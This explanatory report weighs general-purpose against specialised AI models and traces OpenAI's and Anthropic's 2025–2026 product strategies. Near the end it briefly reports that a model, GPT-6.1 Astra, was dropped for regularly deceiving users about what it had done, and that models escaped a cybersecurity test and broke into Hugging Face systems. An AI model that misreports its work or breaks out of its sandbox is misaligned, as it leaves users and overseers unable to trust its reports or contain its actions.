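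OpenAI reported a more recent case in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its o1-ioi system entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, with a strategy that people had designed for the event. The system generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem, then grouped them and chose which to submit. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer model, without any such strategy. With 1,000 candidates per problem, o3 did better than o1-ioi, and it passed the gold-medal threshold with 50 submissions. It had learned some techniques during training, such as writing a slow but simple program to check a clever one. Because o3 was also a stronger model, the result shows that a better model could do without the hand-made strategy, but not how much that strategy had helped o1-ioi.

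These arguments don't quite justify building one model for everything. Sutton was writing about general *methods*, and the program that beat Kasparov could only play chess. A company could follow his lesson by training a hundred narrow systems, each with plenty of data and computation and very little built-in expertise. To justify a single general-purpose model, it also needs transfer between tasks or costs shared across them.

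Sutton isn't sure that large language models are an example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he granted that they use massive computation, but said they were also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton said researchers could always have started from human knowledge, but in practice had failed to move beyond it. His essay therefore supports relying on computation more strongly than it supports relying on language models.

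### One training cost, many uses

Brockman recalled a board member comparing OpenAI to Disney, which makes one film, such as *The Little Mermaid*, and then sells the ride, the lunchbox and the T-shirt. The film is expensive, but each extra product based on it is cheap. (A company still has to choose its lunchboxes, and OpenAI later cancelled its video generator, Sora.)

Building one general model can cost less than building specialised ones if it serves enough applications. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a general model costs $1 billion to train and $5 million to adapt to each application, while a specialised model costs $50 million per application and shares nothing with the others. For 10 applications, the general model costs $1.05 billion and the specialised models cost $500 million. For 100 applications, the general model costs $1.5 billion and the specialised models cost $5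 billion.

The general model saves $45 million on each application, so the break-even point is $1 billion divided by $45 million, or about 22.2 applications. The specialised models cost less for 22 applications, at $1.1 billion against $1.11 billion, but the general model costs less from the 23rd onward, when the totals are $1.115 billion for the general model and $1.15 billion for the specialised ones.

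So far the example leaves out the cost of running the models. Suppose each application handles a billion requests over its lifetime, and a request costs 2 cents on the general model and 0.2 cents on a specialised one. Running an application then costs $20 million on the general model and $2 million on a specialised one. This reduces the general model's saving per application from $45 million to $27 million, so the company now needs 38 applications to break even.

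The cost of errors can be added in the same way. Suppose the general model gets 3% of requests wrong, the specialised model gets 1% wrong, and each mistake costs a dollar to fix. Over a billion requests, the general model would make 20 million more mistakes, which would cost $20 million to fix.

| Invented case | Extra cost of the general model in use, per application | Saving left, per application | Applications needed |
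| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building costs only | None | $45 million | 23 |
| General model costs more to run | $18 million | $27 million | 38 |
| Costs more to run and makes more mistakes | $38 million | $7 million | 143 |
| Costs more to run, with 2.5 billion requests each | $45 million | None | No number is enough |

In the last row, heavy use favours a specialised model because, when people repeat a task billions of times, the saving on each request eventually pays for a separate model. A general model works best for a large number of small tasks, such as AI Dungeon, for which nobody would have spent $50 million on a separate model.

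Some mistakes can't be fixed cheaply. A hospital that finds a model too unreliable won't use it at any price, so poor reliability also reduces the number of applications, as it seems to have done with GPT-3. But if the general model makes fewer mistakes than the specialised ones, it saves more money and reaches break-even sooner.

The two strategies also put money at risk at different times. A company that chooses applications first can stop after one failure, having lost $50 million, while a company that builds a general model first commits $1 billion before it knows whether 23 uses exist.

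### How much cheaper are smaller models?

A tenfold gap in running costs is realistic. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that agents mostly make simple, repetitive requests that don't need a large general-purpose model. According to *Exstill* (2026), the paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that small models could handle 40–70% of the large-model calls in three open agent frameworks. It is a position paper, so these figures are better read as part of an argument than as results from working businesses.

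Measured prices can differ by far more. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers the narrow task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" refers to a riverbank or a financial institution. The cheapest of the high-accuracy systems, a small Qwen model, cost $8.80 per million items and got 85.6% right. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting cost $10,700 per million and got 95.6% right. The price difference would matter a great deal to a publisher tagging a whole library but would be negligible for someone checking a thousand sentences.

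Medical questions show a similar pattern. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a thousand correct answers cost $3.29 from GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.32 from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the two models differed in accuracy by one percentage point. But most of the smaller models in the study fell well short of human experts, so a buyer couldn't just pick the cheapest.

These two studies are about model size, not specialisation, because the cheap models in them were also general-purpose. A company can save a lot of money by using a smaller general model without specialising. It can also combine sizes, using a large model for the difficult steps and small ones for the routine calls, much like the old "big switch" design.

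### What specialised models can still do better

DeepMind, a company that aimed to build general AI, also built the best-known successful specialised system, AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In late 2020, its second version was tested in CASP, a regular blind test in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. It did so well that many biologists considered the basic problem largely solved for single proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

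AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and being able to do unrelated tasks, such as writing poems, wouldn't have made it more useful to biologists. It had a precise task, a public archive of known structures to learn from and a clear measure of success. Its designers also built in considerable biology and geometry, such as comparisons between related proteins from different species. It learned from data, as Sutton would want, but it didn't purely fit the pattern he described, in which computation beats expertise. Some researchers conclude that AI research in general should aim at specialisation, but one success can't settle that.

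More recent specialised models tend to be adapted general models. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 330 multiple-choice problems based on current materials science research, most of them about experimental results. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, the best result for a general-purpose model, while a small open Qwen model scored 36.7%. After further training on materials science, the Qwen model scored 55.4%, a statistical tie with Astra, and its average on general tests didn't fall. Chen and colleagues used the benchmark to guide that training, which gave the adapted model an advantage that Astra lacked, but it also improved on public materials tests.

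This complicates the cost example, because the team didn't have to pay for the Qwen model's original training, so its specialised model cost far less than one built from nothing. When developers give away good general models, specialisation becomes much cheaper for everyone else, and the owner of a closed general model has more trouble earning back the billion it spent. Many specialised models now depend on a general model that somebody else built.

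Translation is a good test because it is a narrow task that general models also do well. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from the Hunyuan team at the Chinese company Tencent, describes a translation model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. It averaged 88.5 out of 100 on the team's general translation tests, compared with 88.0 for the best general model answering directly. Several general models did better when they could reason before answering, which costs more. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, averaged 92.1. These are Tencent's own tests, and two AI models judged the translations.

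In the same comparison, Tower-Plus-72B, another, much larger specialised translation model, averaged 54.0, and Microsoft's commercial translator averaged 71.1. Both scored well below the leading general models. Specialising is worthwhile only if the specialised model keeps up with general models, which improve without any effort from the translation company.

Narrow tasks can suit specialized models even better. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), models with under a billion parameters, tuned to pick out relations between people and things in a text, rivalled the best general models. The general models weren't tuned for the task, so the comparison was a little unfair, but many customers face the same choice. The small models also ran on consumer hardware, so users didn't have to send their documents to another company.

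On harder and more open-ended questions, general models have often scored higher than specialised ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests reasoning about real experiments. On average, 24 general models scored 37.3% and four science-specialised models scored 25.0%. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% on medical cases, well ahead of the best medical model. Differences in size make both results harder to interpret, since the specialised models are often much smaller. MedGemma, Google's 27-billion-parameter medical model, scored 5.9%, about the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash.

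MedGemma's results suggest that specialising helps more with reading medical images than with answering written questions. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared it with larger Gemini models from 2025. On a set of chest X-rays held out of its training, MedGemma scored 49.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0. On written questions in the style of medical licensing exams, Gemini was ahead, with 93.9% against 86.2%. General training probably prepared Gemini less well for the X-rays because carefully labelled ones are scarce, whereas explanations of medicine are all over the internet.

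### Two studies of doctors' questions

Researchers have also compared the two approaches directly in medicine, and the result is disputed. OpenEvidence is a specialised AI tool that answers doctors' questions and cites medical literature. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published a study in which three general-purpose models outperformed it. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers worried the general models had already been trained on the answers to the public test questions, so the team added 100 real questions from doctors and had 12 physicians judge the answers. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the team of hiding a conflict of interest. Oermann stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its interests properly.

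Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) then found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out about even, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21.1 points. OpenEvidence conducted the survey itself, and only 1.2% of the doctors it emailed completed it. Its lead was smaller but remained among doctors who had no account with it.

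The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took most of their questions from OpenEvidence's users, and they report that the NYU team took its real questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT. In each study, the winner was the kind of system that people had chosen to ask those questions. Adam Rodman, a doctor who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up things like drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

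### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers in the European Union also had to deal with the difference between building a general model first and choosing applications first. The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates many AI systems according to the purpose their provider intends. Software that ranks job applicants is normally "high-risk", so its provider has to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A provider of software that recommends films has none of these duties, even if the underlying technology is identical.

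Regulating AI by its intended purpose suits an application-first company, which can state that purpose before it writes any code, but not a company that releases a model to find out what people will do with it. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no separate category for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the gap hard to ignore.

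Under the final Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has duties whatever its customers use the model for. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training material. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these duties. Other duties depend on how the model is used. If a recruitment firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm can become the legal provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties of that role.

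The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold for either. Providers of the models that might pose the largest risks have extra duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which is easier to check than generality or competence.

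## How has the goal shaped OpenAI's products?

OpenAI's goal has had more effect on its technology than on its list of products. The company has kept investing in one family of general-purpose models, the GPT series, and in 2026 it cancelled or merged several products to concentrate on those models. But a company with no interest in AGI might have made many of the same decisions, since one of those products was reportedly losing a million dollars a day and Anthropic was pulling ahead with business customers.

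### The plan of June 2026

In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), divided the company's history into three phases. OpenAI began as a laboratory researching how to build AGI. It became a product company once that research was useful to other people, and it learned from how they used its releases. It was now entering a third phase, they wrote, in which the main problem was to make advanced AI cheap, safe and easy enough for every person and organisation to benefit from it.

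They also listed three current goals. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher (an AI system that can do AI research), accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

The automated researcher is the only goal with a date. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028, AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. Almost anything a business will pay for could count towards the economic goal. Altman and Pachocki didn't say what a personal AGI would have to be able to do, but they did say that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that people should go on deciding what is worth doing. That makes a personal AGI sound more like a very capable assistant than like the Charter's autonomous systems that outperform people at most paid work.

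### How ChatGPT came out

In its research phase, OpenAI had no products for the goal to shape. Altman recalled in early 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, that there was "no plan for a product" and no business model, and that the founders expected to publish papers. Their first systems learned to play video games. Brockman connected that work to a larger aim in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that as early as November 2015 they imagined an AI that would look at the pixels on a screen and work the keyboard and mouse, because such a system could take on any task people do with a computer.

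OpenAI's products began with GPT-3. Altman told Stratechery that customers built real businesses on the GPT-3 API in only one category, copywriting. But developers also kept going to a test page called the Playground just to chat with the model. OpenAI had considered making a chatbot before the API but decided that its models weren't good enough.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI planned to launch a chatbot with it. Instead, at the end of November, the company released ChatGPT as a "research preview" using the older, weaker GPT-3.5. Altman and Brockman give different reasons for this. Altman thought that if people first saw GPT-4 and the chat interface on the same day, it would feel as if a machine had passed the Turing test, in which a judge can't tell a machine's conversation from a person's. He preferred to introduce them one at a time. Brockman wanted OpenAI's systems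 for serving a large language model to the public to be "battle-tested" before GPT-4 arrived.

Both reasons could be true, though the two men gave them years later. Many staff expected ChatGPT to flop. OpenAI had to pay the roughly 200 people who tried it before the launch.

Brockman told Stratechery that every system that could break during the launch did, and that the login page was the bottleneck for a while. Engineers hurriedly moved more efficient code from research into the public service. Altman thinks it was lucky that they launched with the weaker model, because GPT-4 would have attracted even more people when the company could barely cope with the ones it had. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

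The goal explains why OpenAI had a powerful general model with no particular use in mind, but not why it became a consumer business. Altman says he never wanted to run one and had hoped to run a laboratory that worked out how to make AGI. By 2025 he had adjusted to the change. When asked which would be worth more in five years, a website with a billion daily users or the best model in the world, he chose the website. He said, "I don't think we can succeed at just doing one thing," and wanted three or four products on the scale of ChatGPT.

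### Why OpenAI dropped Sora but kept image generation

In September 2025, OpenAI released an app for Sora, its video generator, that let people put themselves into short AI-generated videos. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the app went to the top of Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January, downloads had fallen 45%. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app, the website and the API. A deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion also ended.

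Brockman gave Kantrowitz a technical explanation the following month, saying that Sora belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from GPT models. GPT models predict their output piece by piece, while diffusion models such as Sora start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture or video is left. A company that develops both kinds has to pay for two research programmes, and progress on one may do little for the other. The image generator in ChatGPT uses the GPT architecture, so OpenAI could keep it and benefit from work it was already doing on GPT models.

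A simpler explanation is that images were popular and Sora was failing. Kotaku's *OpenAI's Video Plagiarism App Sora Was Reportedly Losing $1 Million A Day* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sora's daily users had fallen from a peak of a million to fewer than 500,000. A loss of $1 million a day on 500,000 daily users is $2 per user per day, or about $730 a year. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription, which included some use of Sora, at $20 a month, or $240 a year. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported that Sora had also fallen behind competing video models and that OpenAI had dropped its plans to put video generation into ChatGPT.

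Sora was both on the wrong branch of research for OpenAI's goal and a commercial failure, so its cancellation can't show which mattered more. OpenAI's decision to keep Sora's research team is more informative. The team stayed on to work on simulating the physical world, as a step towards useful robots, though Brockman admitted that robotics was still partly a research project. OpenAI would have had less reason to keep the team if it only wanted to stop losing money than if it wanted AI to do nearly everything people do, which will eventually require robots.

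Although its model could serve almost any application, OpenAI had to choose among them because chips were scarce. Each request to a model occupies processors that could be answering another request or training the next model, and a video occupies them for much longer than a paragraph does. The cost argument for one general model is that each extra use helps pay for the training, but when chips are scarce, each extra use also takes capacity from the others. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and that it didn't have enough computing power even for those. Entertainment was a lower priority.

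### Programming contests and real code

Brockman conceded to Kantrowitz that OpenAI had let a competitor get ahead in programming, the most valuable kind of hard problem. He said OpenAI's models had the best results in programming contests but had "never seen someone's real world codebase, which is messy".

A contest problem fits on a page, specifies exactly what the program must do, and comes with tests for checking the answer. A company's code may run to thousands of files, with undocumented conventions and unfinished fixes, and the person in charge may change their mind halfway through the work. Contests were attractive for training because a computer could check every answer. Brockman said OpenAI started with maths and programming problems for this reason, and has had less success teaching models things like poetry, which are much harder to grade.

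Around the middle of 2025, OpenAI assigned a team to work on the gaps. The team collected training data and built practice environments in which the model had to do ordinary software engineering and handle odd interruptions. By April 2026 Brockman, judging his own company's product, thought OpenAI had caught up except on user interfaces. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by February of that year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*.

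Aiming at general ability probably contributed to this. A company that expects its next model to be better at everything has less reason to study how one group of customers works. In early 2025 Altman told Stratechery that nobody was yet doing agentic coding "for real", and when asked whether the obstacle was the product or the model, he answered, "Model problem." Brockman's later account puts much more of the blame on usability. He also said OpenAI's researchers now think about how people will use a model while they are developing it.

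The goal can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic also wants to build extremely general AI and it turned its attention to real code sooner. OpenAI also had trouble with the general model. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that Altman told TIME the company had made missteps in product direction and had fallen behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. ChatGPT's success may have hidden the problem. Brockman told Stratechery that people who use a chatbot in place of a search engine don't necessarily benefit from a more intelligent model. He partly accepted the charge that OpenAI had been late to agents.

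### One application on one harness

By early 2026, OpenAI had separate desktop applications for chat, coding (Codex) and web browsing (Atlas). Fidji Simo, then one of its most senior executives, wrote in an internal memo quoted by eWeek that "fragmentation has been slowing us down".

OpenAI had also built several slightly different versions of the harness, the software around an agent's model that supplies context, memory and tools. If a manager asks an agent to find out why a department overspent, the harness gives the model the request and a list of available tools. When the model calls a tool to open a spreadsheet, the harness opens it and returns the contents. The model then calls another tool to run a calculation, gets the result, and saves a note about what it has found. This loop continues until the report is finished. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI would keep one version of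 the harness, which could serve a particular field through a thin extra layer, such as a plugin for finance or law.

Codex was the natural starting point because its harness could already use tools and work with files. Brockman had thought of it as a product for programmers but came to believe that the underlying technology was "mostly not about code at all". He told Stratechery that two years earlier people would have said an agent needed to hold an enormous amount of text in view at once, but that keeping notes in a scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far".

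OpenAI released the merged application on 9 July 2026. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project and produce documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Codex app became part of a new ChatGPT desktop app with a built-in browser, and OpenAI began to wind down Atlas. OpenAI reported that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over a million of them for work other than software development. This is decent evidence that a coding agent could do other jobs, since those million people had adopted a tool designed for programmers.

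The integration was still incomplete. OpenAI explained that conversations with Work in the cloud didn't appear in Work on the desktop. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted this explanation and called it an unsuccessful attempt at clarification.

Brockman summed up the idea in September, when an interviewer asked whether ChatGPT's popularity with consumers had distracted OpenAI from businesses. He answered that OpenAI didn't want to do two things: "We want to build one AGI, one system, one unified stack." He meant that people should use the same system at home and at work, and that OpenAI should build the underlying technology only once. Eighteen months earlier, Altman had said nearly the opposite about doing one thing.

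He can't have meant a single model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe different models for chat and for Work and Codex. Within chat, paying customers get GPT-6 Sol, while free users get the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Developers who use GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice model, can also have it keep talking while another model reasons and uses tools, according to release notes from OpenAI (2026). These products share a family of models, a user account and, increasingly, a harness.

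As models improve, the layers built on top of them may become even thinner. OpenAI's staff had carefully written "skills", instructions that show a model how to do particular jobs inside the company. Brockman said that a number of these skills made the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, perform worse because it could find better methods without them, a result that Sutton's essay would predict.

### What OpenAI has released since September 2026

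OpenAI's releases that autumn included broad agents and specialized products. The November items below come from *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's general release notes, and the December item comes from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September | Dots, agents that keep working between conversations | Some subscribers to the Pro and Business Premium plans |
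| 29 September | Space, for sharing documents and files with colleagues | Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers |
| 2 October | Finances, which analyses a user's bank accounts and investments | Extended to free users in the United States |
| 7 October | GPT-6 in ordinary chat | Paying users first, then free users |
| 16 October | Slides, for making and editing presentations | Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers with Space |
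| 10 November | Business Hub, where firms publish information and can set up a customer-service agent | Verified businesses, with agents limited to some US firms |
| 13 November | Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things | Pro subscribers in the United States |
| 2 December | Wider access to dots | Plus subscribers worldwide |

Dots are the closest thing so far to a "personal AGI". Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each one has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The journalist Casey Newton tested one for the newsletter Platformer. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) recounts that the dot turned down a radio request that clashed with his schedule, and helped with an insurance form by finding his lease and looking things up on city websites. These tasks are varied,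 but one journalist's limited testing can't establish how often a dot fails.

Dots are not available to everyone. Altman told reporters at the launch to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", and two months later users still needed a paid plan. Dots also aren't fully autonomous. Before a dot buys anything, its owner has to review the items and the total and approve the payment, for example with a fingerprint. That fits the June plan's emphasis on human control. The long list of connected apps also shows how much OpenAI still relies on special arrangements. Brockman called Astra's ability to operate ordinary software "almost this universal connector", but OpenAI has kept adding connectors one at a time.

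Use of the agents seems to have grown quickly. In October, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) that Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million weekly users. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 5 million Codex users in July, because OpenAI had since added Work to the desktop app for every plan, including the free one.

The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI used the older GPT-6 Astra for dots instead. A company selling an agent with access to people's email has an obvious commercial reason to reject a model that deceives users, whatever the company thinks about AGI.

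The automated AI researcher is mainly for OpenAI's own use. Brockman told Kantrowitz that it would do everything one of the company's research scientists does, under supervision, much as an intern works under a senior researcher. Some of OpenAI's engineering already works a little like this. A month before a deadline for its Jalapeño chip, the engineers had a model look for more improvements to the design instead of stopping to study those it had already made. They did this because they could verify that the results were correct without understanding them, and they read the changes afterwards. But OpenAI has also slowed some of its research. eWeek reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause came after models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which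 hosts AI models.

### Health and other chosen applications

In 2020 Brockman argued against a medical product because it would mean giving up on the "G" in AGI. By 2026 OpenAI had a team working on health and was selling to hospitals. It launched Health in ChatGPT on 23 July. From late September, users could select a medical record or a chart of their own measurements and have ChatGPT explain it.

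Brockman told Stratechery that about 300 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT health questions. OpenAI was building one product for individual clinicians and another for hospitals. He hoped that connecting users, clinicians and hospitals would make it possible, for example, to find patients for clinical trials they would otherwise never hear about. The 300 million figure is OpenAI's own and doesn't measure how many people get good advice.

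OpenAI released a general product first, noticed what people were using it for, and then built something more specific for them, so this is not quite the application-first strategy. The objection of 2020 was now much weaker, because OpenAI could build a health product without having to stop developing the general model. It has specialised further in biology, where approved laboratories can use a model called GPT-Rosalind for life-science research.

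Some of the newer products also need things that a more intelligent model couldn't provide. Finances shows Americans their credit scores because OpenAI connected it to the credit agency Experian. Wallet needs cards issued by banks and shops that will accept a purchase from an agent. OpenAI has built quite a few special versions for particular fields since April, when Brockman said users generally wouldn't need them for fields like finance because the merged application would be so broad.

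### Other reasons for the refocusing

Competition with Anthropic explains much of what OpenAI did in 2026. According to the TIME figures in eWeek, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August, while OpenAI's was about $40 billion. OpenAI responded by moving people and computing power towards coding and office work, and in July it earned more from businesses than from consumers for the first time. Any firm would probably do the same if a rival had found better customers. But competition doesn't explain why OpenAI added a virtual fitting room to ChatGPT in October, or why it kept investing in health questions from people on free plans.

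The computing shortage is a strong explanation for the end of Sora. A loss of $365 million a year would have been about 1% of OpenAI's revenue at the August rate, so the company could probably have afforded it, but the chips were harder to replace. The shortage is a weaker explanation for closing Atlas, since a browser does much of its work on the user's machine and OpenAI moved Atlas's AI features into ChatGPT anyway. Saving programmers' time seems a more likely reason.

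The influence of OpenAI's preparation for a stock listing is harder to assess. OpenAI disclosed a confidential filing on the same day that Altman and Pachocki published their plan. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's valuation at $852 billion, and Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI hadn't decided when to list. A company preparing to list has good reason to cut its losses and publish a tidy account of its strategy, so the timing calls for some caution in reading the three phases. The product changes came earlier. OpenAI cancelled Sora eleven weeks before the disclosure, and it had been working publicly on the merged application since the start of March, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. Investors could still have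 influenced those decisions, because OpenAI was raising money throughout. Field reported that on the day OpenAI dropped Sora, it also said it would add $10 billion to a funding round, for a total of more than $120 billion.

A company with no plan to build AGI might also have closed an expensive app that people were abandoning, and charged for its best agent before making it free. Companies without that goal also merge products. WeChat in China and Grab in Southeast Asia each put many services into a single app.

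The goal better explains what OpenAI put at the centre of the merged application. OpenAI needed a better coding agent to catch up with Claude Code, but it went further and made the agent into one meant to carry out any task on a computer, which Brockman says the founders had in mind in 2015. It also put an automated researcher first among its goals, although most of its customers will never use one. eWeek noted that OpenAI was still pursuing humanoid robots and possibly brain-computer interfaces while it was cutting products. A shortage of chips or an approaching stock listing would not lead a company to take on those projects.

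## How do other developers turn similar goals into products?

Developers whose goals resemble OpenAI's have built quite different businesses. Anthropic sells mainly to companies, especially to their programmers. Google and Meta put their models into services that advertisers pay for. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, went two years without selling anything. A company's products seem to depend more on its existing customers and money than on how it words its goal.

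### Anthropic and the programmers

Anthropic stated its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. The stated purpose doesn't specify a product or a level of AI ability, such as human-level.

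*Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) traces Anthropic's business to a single technical bet on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers add parameters, training data and computation. Four of the seven co-founders had helped write a paper on scaling laws, and they left OpenAI ten months after it came out.

That bet wasn't specific to software engineers, but they turned out to be excellent customers. A software company usually earns a fixed amount per user, whereas Anthropic earns more when a customer uses its models more. Hobart reports that business users at the 95th percentile of Claude Code spend about 20 times as much a month as business users who don't use it. Some of the programs engineers write also call an AI model. If an engineer uses Claude to build a trip planner that runs on Claude, Anthropic gets paid for the coding and again whenever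 somebody plans a trip.

Anthropic also learned what these customers needed by studying sessions in which Claude had failed. *拆解Anthropic*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, describes how the company handled complaints in July 2023 that Claude 2 was bad at following instructions. The complaints were too vague for researchers to do much with, so Dianne Penn, the company's first technical product manager, and her team read failed sessions that users had agreed to share. In about 80% of the early complaints of this kind, Claude had failed to produce correct JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data.

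A missing bracket is a minor flaw in a chatbot's answer, but it can stop an agent at its first step because the next program rejects the request. The team could test for correct JSON and train the model to produce it. By Brockman's account, OpenAI didn't assign a team to deal with the messiness of real code until around the middle of 2025. The comparison is slightly biased in Anthropic's favor, since 华尔街见闻 set out to explain a success that had already happened.

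Anthropic took in $376 million in the first three months of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, its quarterly revenue had grown to $11.6 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, reports that more than 11,900 customers were paying at least $100,000 a year, up from more than 950 a year earlier, and about 250 were paying at least $10 million. About 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic.

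Anthropic's revenue is large for a young company but tiny compared with its ambition. It told investors that knowledge workers around the world did more than $40 trillion worth of work in 2025. Its annualized sales in the second quarter of 2026 were just over 0.1% of that. Growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third, according to preliminary figures. Customers who choose a model for its ability can switch when a rival's is better, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of rivals.

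### "Closing the loop"

Mowshowitz, who went through the filing section by section, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop". Anthropic explains the phrase in *When AI builds itself* with a timeline of its own work. Between 2021 and 2023, its staff wrote code and documents themselves. Then they began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, dated only "20XX?", agents would build and train new models, and Claude could continuously improve its own successors. Anthropic describes this outcome as possible but not inevitable.

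Under the plan, coding agents serve both Anthropic's customers and its own research. A programmer at a bank and a researcher at Anthropic want many of the same abilities in an agent, such as navigating a large codebase, changing it, running tests and working out why they failed. Improving Claude Code for the bank therefore gives Anthropic's researchers a better tool, and if they use it to build a better model, the bank has a reason to remain a customer. OpenAI's automated researcher has much less to do with the everyday questions that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT.

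AI progress depends on more than coding, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, where "labour" includes work done by AI. Doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour with the same chips, or twice as much of both labour and computation. On this model, Anthropic needs the bank's money to buy computation about as much as it needs a better coding agent.

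According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. Companies fill prospectuses with warnings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so one warning is weak evidence of a strategy. Its spending is better evidence. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic put about $60 of every $100 of revenue into research and development in the first half of 2026, or nearly $10 billion, compared with less than $15 for the direct cost of serving paying customers. (The low second figure excludes the computing behind free accounts.)

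Anthropic's staff already work this way to some extent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's statement that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research. Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though progress could easily have increased much less than code output.

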